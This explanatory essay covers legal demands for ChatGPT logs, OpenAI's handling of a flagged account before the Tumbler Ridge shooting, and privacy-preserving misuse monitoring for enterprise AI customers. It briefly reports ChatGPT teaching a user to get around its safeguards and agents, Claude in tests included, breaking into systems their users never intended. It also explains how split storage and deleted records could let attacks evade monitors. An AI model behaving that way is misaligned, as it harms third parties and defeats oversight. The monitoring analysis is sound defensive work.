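A group of news publishers has obtained millions of ChatGPT conversations through a copyright lawsuit. Most of what they received was ordinary chat history, which OpenAI had stored so that users could return to it. Using that history in someone else's lawsuit looks like function creep, as the new uses of phone bills and contact-tracing data did. Canadian police have also received information about a mass shooter's use of ChatGPT, from an account that OpenAI's safety system had flagged and a person had reviewed. Reporting a threat is much closer to the purpose of a safety record.

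### An order to keep deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train models, and other publishers later joined the case. They also claimed that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced their articles, and they wanted to use conversation logs to show how often this happened. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes about evidence, refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

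By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would. In *Order*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) then directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. It said the publishers were only speculating that they might find something useful. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Wang thought it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit because nobody yet knew whether the deletions would bias the evidence.

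Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is a fair reason not to assume deleted chats resemble the rest. But people also delete conversations about an illness or a divorce, and the order required OpenAI to keep those too.

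OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of web domains the publishers named, wherever the users are. OpenAI says the stored data runs from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team can open it, solely to meet legal obligations. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted that month were still awaiting removal when OpenAI received the order.

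The table compares this order with the later one to hand over a sample.

| Conversations | Why OpenAI had the text | Covered by the 2025 preservation order? | In the sample of 20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats on personal accounts | So that users could return to them | Only if the user deleted them | Yes, if chosen at random |
| Deleted and temporary chats | They were awaiting removal | Yes | No |
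| ChatGPT Team (later Business) | For the customer | Yes, if deleted | No |
| API without zero data retention | Partly to detect abuse, for up to 30 days | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention | It stored none | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | For the customer | No | No |

The preservation order covered some safety records as well as chat history. When a business used the API without saving any data, OpenAI normally kept its text only in the abuse-monitoring log, for 30 days. The order required OpenAI to keep that text indefinitely for a lawsuit unrelated to abuse.

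### Twenty million conversations for two hundred

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. This final sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the final sample left out temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so most users' chats weren't in the sample.

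The publishers wanted the whole sample of 20 million conversations. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that it had only agreed to create a sample in which the parties could search for relevant chats. It cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had a particular connection to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample.

OpenAI proposed searching the sample for chats that contained key terms or runs of words matching the articles. The publishers could analyse the remaining chats through metadata, such as classifier labels, without reading anyone's messages. The company had started removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the sample, but argued that this would not make the chats harmless to disclose, because someone's account of their finances or immigration status is still private without their name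 on it. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had let the Times withhold its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, while the ChatGPT users had no say in the case.

Wang considered the users' privacy concerns sincere but ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. She reasoned that chats containing copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and the rest to OpenAI's defence, because they showed what else people use ChatGPT for. She expected little burden on users once identifying details were removed.

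On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld her decision and her rejection of the search proposal, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

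Wang's view of relevance resembles the US government's argument about phone records, since it would make every conversation relevant. The court's order was much narrower in practice. It covered a sample, both sides argued about it in public, and the publishers had no interest in identifying anyone. Still, European data minimisation would first require asking whether a smaller disclosure would have been enough, a question that did not decide this case. Stein's point about voluntary disclosure also doesn't apply to people whom users mentioned in their chats.

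OpenAI used an AI tool to remove private details from the sample, which it delivered in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' name for themselves in court filings, Wang put that at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. The publishers say this version still hides some of their own names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for copied articles.

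### A dataset built for internal checks

OpenAI told the court that it could not readily search its logs because it compresses older conversations for storage. The News Plaintiffs say they later learned that by June 2023 OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations and removed identifying details from them. It had done so for an internal project on how often ChatGPT repeats published text.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce those 78 million conversations and another set of 10 million, according to the order as quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that all of them date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied text. OpenAI later said that the larger set had been available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025.

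This part of the dispute is the most relevant to safety oversight because OpenAI had made these copies to check how its own product behaved, and its opponents could then demand them as evidence. A company that archives conversations to study misuse should expect similar demands, even if it has removed the names.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting logs after the preservation order, and that more than a million of the 20 million conversations they had selected were gone before OpenAI could deliver them. Their lawyer accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). These are one side's allegations, although Wang had said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI had promised users that it would delete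 their chats and was then ordered to keep them, and for over a year nobody outside the company could tell whether it had deleted or kept them.

The copyright question is also still open. In early November the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### The account OpenAI did not report

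OpenAI's blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explains what the company does when it detects a user planning to harm others. It sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For teenagers, the company may alert a parent if its system and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

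OpenAI had already used this procedure on the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In June 2025 the user described scenes of gun violence over several days and triggered automated alerts, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Israel National News. Employees disagreed about whether the threat was real. Some wanted to notify Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

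OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered whether the shooter had broken its rules and whether to inform the police. It banned the shooter's account but found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI later disclosed that the shooter had a second account, so the ban did not keep them off the service.

In February 2026 the shooter, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound (1News, 2026). OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police with information about the shooter and their use of ChatGPT, which the police confirmed, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI evidently still had some record of the account eight months after banning it, well beyond the 30 days it allows for ordinary deleted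 chats.

In September, an American journalist published more of the conversations. The journalist found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The shooter also reportedly used it for tactical advice (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). OpenAI's defence concerns only what the company could see in June 2025, so whether these reports weaken that defence depends on when each conversation took place and on which account.

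### After the shooting

Canadian ministers described their first meeting with OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting as "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. The company then revised its safety procedures and said it would report the same account to the police if discovered today.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these people were dangerous. It also announced that ChatGPT would:

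- give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking;
- answer more cautiously if recent chats contain warning signs of violence;
- end some conversations in which a person seems fixated on harming others.

The second change is a new use of chat history, because what someone wrote last week can now affect the answer they get today. It is much less intrusive than a police report, and a mistake only makes the answer less helpful.

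The government of British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on September 21, 2026. They claim that OpenAI flagged the account and chose not to tell the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) explains that no court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company. Since the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people their patients threaten. But a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have seen only a few flagged messages.

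If the province wins because OpenAI had looked at the account, a company that never looks at accounts might appear safer from lawsuits. A court could avoid rewarding such companies by asking what a careful provider should have noticed, but that test would push providers to monitor more.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give the government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The New York case suggests that a court could order the company to hand it over. Sharma has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*).

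### How low should the threshold be?

People who want companies to report more can point out that a would-be attacker has no reason to tell a chatbot the date and place. A rule that requires signs of imminent planning will therefore miss people who reveal only a fixation. The police may also know things that the company doesn't, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether a school has complained, so a report that looks weak to OpenAI could give them the information they lack. Banning the account is a poor substitute for reporting, since the user can open another.

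The main argument against reporting more users to the police is that many people write about violence but very few commit it. In an invented example, OpenAI's reviewers examine 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of those users will later attack someone. A strict reporting rule produces 800 reports, which is about the current rate.

| Rule | Accounts reported | Future attackers among them | Share of reports that are right |
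|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 8 | 1 in 100 |
| Lower threshold | 20,000 | 16 | 1 in 1,250 |

Lowering the threshold leads to reports on eight more attackers and another 19,192 people who would have hurt nobody. Some of those people would be novelists, and others would be people in distress, for whom a visit from armed officers could be dangerous. Police could also struggle to examine 20,000 reports properly, and might overlook a real threat.

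Whether the extra reports are worthwhile depends on what the police do with them. Many people would accept an officer checking a gun register if it might prevent eight attacks, but not a search of 20,000 homes. A sensible compromise would be to lower the threshold only for a first check by a specialist unit, which would have to delete the report if it found nothing else. Someone would also need to count how many reports were useful, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did for the phone records.

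US law may limit when a company can volunteer a user's messages to the government. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception allows this when the provider believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that the disclosure can't wait. A user's vague fixation may not meet that condition.

Almost any lower threshold for reporting users to the police would have led to a report in the Tumbler Ridge case, so a fair test of the threshold would also count how many of the other users OpenAI banned for similar messages in 2025 went on to harm anyone. Even with a report, the police might not have prevented the attack.

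### Do people stop asking?

Another objection to reporting more users is that people who fear being reported may stop confiding in chatbots. Some would lose a source of help, and dangerous users could move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider can see the conversation.

The best-known evidence of such deterrence comes from studies of online reading and searching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the Snowden leaks of June 2013, over 32 months in total. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30% after the leaks, depending on the method, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect on Google in 11 countries, where people searched less for terms that raters thought could get them into trouble with the US government.

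Both studies compare periods before and after one event, so other news could explain part of the change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, probably raised interest in terrorism for a while. The studies also can't show whether the people who stopped reading were curious students or potential attackers.

Studies of how monitoring affects web searches are only indirect evidence about chatbots. People tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search box, so they have more to fear from monitoring, but they may also forget about the monitoring during a long, friendly conversation. A better test would show a random half of users a clear notice that staff may read threats and report them, then compare how often each half asks about violence, depression or crime. OpenAI could also check whether such questions fell more in Canada than elsewhere after February 2026. It would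 have to reuse its logs, but it would need only totals, not results for individual users.

### Training and advertising

Companies also want conversations for commercial purposes, such as training models. OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default, and people with personal accounts can turn training off in their settings. OpenAI said the preservation order did not change either policy. The policy for business customers covers their data in general, so it presumably also applies to the copies in abuse-monitoring logs.

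Anthropic lets people with personal accounts refuse training too, but under the consumer terms it introduced in 2025, it may still train on conversations its systems have flagged for safety review. It may do so to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its rules or advance safety research. There is good reason for this exception, since misuse classifiers need real examples and attackers would otherwise opt out. But it also applies to innocent people whose conversations are flagged by mistake, and they can't opt out either.

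Advertising is further from what users expect. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see, except for conversations about subjects such as health, religion and politics. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026 and said it would match them to the conversation, but would not sell chats to advertisers or let them read chats. It also planned to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Anthropic said the following month that it would keep ads out of Claude.

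To keep ads out of conversations about depression, a company has to detect those conversations, which takes a classifier much like the ones it uses for safety. An advertising system could use the classifier's label to detect when someone is vulnerable. A promise not to share the text with advertisers would not prevent this, because the company could use the label without showing anyone the chat. Companies would do better to promise that they will use safety labels in advertising only to block ads.

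Some users say they never agreed to other people reading their chats. In September 2026 two of them filed a proposed class action claiming that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI answered an earlier privacy suit by arguing that the user had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. That argument may be enough to win in an American court, but it is awkward for OpenAI because the company told another court that its users' conversations were too private to hand over.

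## Safety monitoring when the provider cannot read the content

A large company that doesn't want its AI provider's staff to read its prompts can switch providers, which is quicker than suing. In 2026, pressure from such customers led OpenAI and Anthropic to design systems in which software searches a customer's conversations for misuse without the provider's employees seeing the text.

The customers wanted to keep zero data retention, under which a provider stores no prompts or responses after answering. A detector then can't search earlier conversations for signs of an attack spread over several sessions. Both companies now propose to store the conversations where their own staff can't open them.

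### From a 30-day rule to a public beta

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, which it calls covered models. The first were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. The rule changed nothing for people with personal accounts or businesses on ordinary terms, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Businesses with zero data retention had to give up either that setting or the covered models.

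Anthropic argued mainly that some attacks show up only across many requests. To limit the intrusion, it restricted human review to flagged conversations and promised to delete the rest automatically. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum, with longer storage during a safety investigation or when the law requires it. On some cloud platforms, the cloud company keeps the text instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, retains prompts to Fable 5.1 for its own human safety review and doesn't have to share them with Anthropic.

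Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why many customers accepted the security argument but couldn't accept the rule. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. Banks, law firms and drug makers also work under strict rules about who may see inside information, privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

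OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, presenting it as a way to keep offering zero data retention. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, twelve weeks after its retention requirement took effect. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide, so the work probably began before OpenAI's preview. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pushback from enterprises.

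Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary zero data retention. It had called retention "essential" in August, but then let some of its largest customers do without it for nearly three months. It limited the exception to their internal business applications, kept its real-time classifiers running and reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement after misuse. A well-known bank is an unlikely attacker, but its credentials could be stolen, and Anthropic had given stolen customer credentials as one of its reasons for keeping data.

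Both systems had reached customers by late 2026, at least in part. OpenAI had promised to start its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Its developer documentation now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as a setting and refers to the white paper. In late November, Anthropic gave enterprise customers the option to keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The system is in public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's still to come (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Retention by the provider remains the default for all covered models, including Fable 5.2, released in November.

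### One stolen key, three designs

Suppose someone steals the pump manufacturer's API key. On Monday the thief asks a model about weaknesses in the software a hospital uses. On Wednesday the thief asks for a remote-access program, and on Friday asks which security tools would detect it.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic stores all three conversations. Its software compares them and flags the account, and an approved reviewer opens the text. The reviewer can see that the questions have nothing to do with pumps and can suspend the key.

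With Private Safety Processing, the manufacturer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated system examines them together and sends OpenAI only a category and a severity, such as "cyberattack, high". The manufacturer gets the full alert. Its security staff look up the sessions in their own records, find that no employee wrote them and cancel the key. If OpenAI has already suspended the account, the manufacturer can send OpenAI the relevant text to show what happened.

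With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the conversations go into the manufacturer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of recent traffic and creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses. The manufacturer's staff can fetch it from storage or receive it with their other security alerts, according to Pogorelec, and then investigate.

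| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | On infrastructure the customer controls | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who operates the detector | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | Anthropic; on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed versions, the cloud company |
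| What the detector sends out | A flag that lets reviewers open the text | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | A Safety Case for the customer, without the text |
| Who investigates | Approved reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| How a customer appeals | No procedure in the retention policy | By sharing its own records with OpenAI | No procedure in the announcement |

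The new Anthropic system consists of customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Customers switch on each part separately, so a company could keep the text in its own storage and still leave Anthropic's human review in place.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and for every read. Storage should be cheap, since a billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, come to about 4 gigabytes, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days, although agents that resend long conversations would add a lot. Staff cost more than storage, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

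### How much text "zero retention" covers

OpenAI has more than one version of Private Safety Processing, and in one of them it stores the text. The table follows OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Setting | What OpenAI keeps | Who at OpenAI may read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | No text; the customer must set up its own storage | Nobody | When OpenAI approves the customer and the customer sets it up |
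| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off" | Text in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs | Nobody, unless the law requires it | When OpenAI withdraws zero retention for a model from a particular customer, with written notice |
| Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Human reviewers | The same, but only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe-risk activity |
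| Any of these, if an image may show child sexual abuse | The image | Human reviewers | Always |

The last row exists because US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Its scanner checks images and files as customers submit them, and OpenAI keeps any flagged image regardless of the customer's setting. If the scanner mistakenly flags an innocent family photograph, a human reviewer will look at it.

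OpenAI promised in August that Private Safety Processing would let it continue to offer zero data retention, but it reserves the right to move a customer to Safety Retention or Private Retention for chosen models. It must have a serious reason to impose Safety Retention, but the documentation requires only advance written notice for Private Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, at least on its newer interfaces. In its preview, OpenAI described storage on its own machines with keys that the customer controls. The developer documentation's description of Private Retention promises encryption but doesn't specify who holds the key.

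Zero data retention has also always had smaller exceptions. At OpenAI it covers only some interfaces. If a customer uploads a file for later use, starts a batch of jobs or fine-tunes a model on its own examples, OpenAI keeps the material until the customer deletes it. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may also store the numbers a model has computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that runs the model. It keeps the answers from background tasks on disk for about ten minutes. When a model sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

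Anthropic's exception for fighting misuse could be very broad. If it let Anthropic keep any conversation that might turn out to be part of an attack, little of the promise would remain. But Anthropic then wouldn't have needed the June rule, so it has presumably read the exception more narrowly.

### Proving which program reads the text

A customer who accepts automated monitoring still has to trust the provider, which could promise that the detector sends out only a category and a severity while running a program that copies everything. Confidential computing partly addresses this problem. It lets a program work on data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts this part of the memory and blocks access from other programs, including the operating system.

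Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is inside. It usually works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and publishes the means to check its signatures.
2. When the sealed environment starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one character of the program gives a completely different fingerprint.
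3. The customer's computer sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing that number, which proves the report is new, along with the fingerprint and an encryption key that exists only inside the environment.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts. Only if both match does it encrypt the data with the new key and send it.

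Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a system for the app's AI features, using confidential-computing hardware from AMD and NVIDIA. In a paper on AI inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe confidential computing as a way to protect both a customer's data from the provider and the provider's model from thieves.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. A customer who can't examine the code learns only that the program's fingerprint is the same as yesterday's. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system of this kind, notes that Google's Private AI Compute is hard to verify because outsiders can inspect neither its source code nor the finished program. The same paper describes Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs as a high-level overview with nothing to deploy. Apple went further in 2024, when it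 began publishing the software images that run on its Private Cloud Compute servers so that researchers could analyze them.

The chip's protections can also fail. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secrets, including attestation keys, from sealed environments on recent Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Unlike most outside hackers, the provider or its cloud company always has physical access, and confidential computing is supposed to keep both of them out.

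This may not matter yet, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in their announcements that customers could check the detector through remote attestation. Both wrote about storage and keys, and Anthropic also wrote about access policies and audit logs. OpenAI is at least interested in attestation. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a team there that builds privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali also names appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems these designs raise.

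### What holding the key achieves

Customer-held keys give weaker protection than the name suggests, because the detector must use the key to decrypt text before it can search for an attack. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, a guide to its general feature for customer-managed keys, tells the customer to create a key in Amazon's key service and give Anthropic access to it.

Control of the key is still useful to the customer, who can withdraw access, making the stored text unreadable to Anthropic, and can log every use of the key. If the detector normally reads 4 gigabytes a day and one night reads 120, the customer can ask why. But the log shows only that the detector read the text, not what it did with the text afterward.

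OpenAI argues that its employees can't read the content because they have no copy of the keys. This protects the text from a curious employee who finds the storage, but less so from an engineer who can change the detector and use it to read the text. The model also has to process every prompt on the provider's or cloud company's machines to answer it. Encrypting the stored copy protects the text after that, when most of the risk of leaks, lawsuits and staff browsing arises.

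The narrow signal limits how much content a detector can leak. Suppose the detector can send one of 16 categories and one of four severities. That makes 64 possible alerts, so each one carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. A 1,000-word email takes about 48,000 bits as plain text, so a detector built to leak it uncompressed would have to send 8,000 alerts, which somebody would notice. Adding a free-text field for "context" would remove this protection, because a single alert could then hold the whole email.

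A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, but a description of them could reveal nearly as much. The customer who receives the Safety Case already has the text, so this matters little unless Anthropic also gets a copy. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it does.

### When the customer is the suspect

Both designs leave the investigation to the customer. That works well when the customer is the victim, and poorly when it is the culprit.

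| Who causes the harm | Does the customer want to stop it? | Does the customer want anyone else to know? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen key | Yes, and it may have to pay for the usage | Usually not, but it has little to hide |
| An employee acting against company policy | Usually | Often not |
| An agent that damages the customer's own systems | Yes | Often not |
| An agent that breaks into another organisation | Yes | No, because it could be liable |
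| The customer's own management | No | No |

The fourth row is the most relevant to AI misbehaviour. Anthropic wants its monitoring to catch agents that exploit software flaws to get into internal or external systems when their users didn't intend it. When Claude did this during Anthropic's own tests, the company eventually informed the organisations it could reach and published its findings. A manufacturer whose agent did the same could quietly switch the agent off. Some laws would require the manufacturer to report a breach of its own data, but the organisation the agent entered might never find out.

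Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what they can do about a dishonest customer. OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and can use them to decide on enforcement, so a customer can't suppress an alert by ignoring it. Anthropic emphasises that flags go directly to the customer without requiring review by its own employees. It says its usage rules, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply under the temporary zero-retention arrangement, but it is less clear what Anthropic learns from a Safety Case that the customer never opens.

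The companies' best reply is that they choose who gets these terms. Criminals are unlikely to pass for one of the large banks that helped design the system, and most businesses worry far more about stolen credentials than about getting caught misusing the model. A dishonest company could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider monitors its use, but that model would be weaker.

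This filter gets weaker as the terms reach more customers. Anthropic already lets some products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, and it plans to extend the new system to such products. Suppose a software company passes Anthropic's checks and has 5,000 business customers. An alert about one of them may go to a security team that has never met the people involved and whose employer earns money from their subscription. The software company may review alerts well, since it doesn't want to lose its access, but Anthropic would be relying on that company's judgement about which customers are safe.

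### Attacks that use several customers' accounts

Anthropic justified retaining data partly by the need to compare it across accounts, and OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks it wants to catch. Separate storage makes such coordination harder to detect if the accounts belong to different customers.

A thief who gets all three parts of a phishing kit through one stolen key completes one of Isak and Dressman's yes/no lists of attack components and triggers an alert. If the thief uses keys from three companies, each company's storage contains only one harmless-looking part, so a detector that examines each store separately won't find all three together.

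The provider could merge the three lists without moving any text, but it would have to take more than a category and a severity out of each customer's storage, including for people who haven't triggered an alert. Using embeddings would have the same problem, and they can reveal much of the text they represent. Linking customers therefore conflicts with the design's privacy, which depends on letting very little data out.

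Account records offer a simpler way to detect a thief using several stolen keys. Zero data retention covers only prompts and responses, so the provider still has network addresses and request times. A thief who used three keys from one address would stand out without any comparison of prompts, though a careful thief would avoid this by using a different address for each key.

Cloud hosting also divides monitoring among companies. Amazon runs the safeguards for Claude on Bedrock, Google runs them for the version it manages, and the data stays in each company's environment. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. It used an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If attackers divided such an operation between Anthropic, Amazon and Google, the three companies would have to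 share findings quickly to recognise it as a single operation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its announcement whether its detector compares different customers' content, or what it would extract to do so.

Letting customers control the storage could also damage the record. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic's customers can apply their own retention policies. If a customer deletes everything after a day, Friday's question about security tools can't be compared with Monday's question. To protect the evidence without receiving any text, a provider could require a minimum retention period and keep a fingerprint of each stored record so that it would notice if the customer changed or removed one. Anthropic mentions a rolling window in its announcement but doesn't give its length or describe what happens if part of it is missing.

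### An alert that nobody else can check

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's architecture entirely workable and sees verification as the hard part. He argues in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report on the preview by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, that zero retention shifts the burden of gathering evidence to the customer but does not remove it. He says the dispute is about who holds the evidence: Anthropic, with its 30-day rule, wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep the alert.

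In an invented example, Private Safety Processing raises 1,100 serious alerts in a month, of which 100 are real, about the same proportion as in the earlier example of a two-step monitor. The customer is a victim in 90 of the real cases and responsible in the other ten. OpenAI asks every customer for an explanation. The victims confirm 90 attacks and cancel the stolen keys. Honest customers report 1,000 false alarms, and the ten guilty customers falsely claim the same.

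OpenAI now has 1,010 replies that look the same, and ten of them are lies. It could believe them all and let the guilty customers continue, or ban all the customers and be wrong 99% of the time. It could also ask for evidence, but guilty customers can send edited text or delay for weeks, and honest customers chose this system because they don't want to hand over text. An appeal is barely voluntary if the business would otherwise lose a service it depends on.

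Still, the system is useful in this example. Although it catches ten fewer attacks than the June rule would, it finds 90 that zero retention alone, which these customers had before, might have missed. It does so without anyone at OpenAI reading the 1,000 innocent customers' conversations.

The provider also loses a way to find its own mistakes. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers can open a flagged conversation and see that the classifier misclassified, for example, a pharmacist's question. With the new system, Anthropic learns of such an error only if the customer reports it. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies may use the stored text to train models or classifiers. Customers will like that promise, but classifiers that are never trained on the hardest real cases may be less accurate than they could be. Customers could offset this by reporting whether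 each alert was right, but they have no obvious reason to do so unless the contract requires it.

One way to test such a system without opening anyone's files is to plant fake attacks. A bank could agree to let testers run 50 simulated campaigns through its account, some in one session and some over several weeks. The provider would learn how many the detector caught and how many alerts the bank's staff investigated within a day. Anthropic and OpenAI have published no detection or false-alarm rates with these announcements, so customers have little other evidence of how well the detectors work.

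### Changing what the detector looks for

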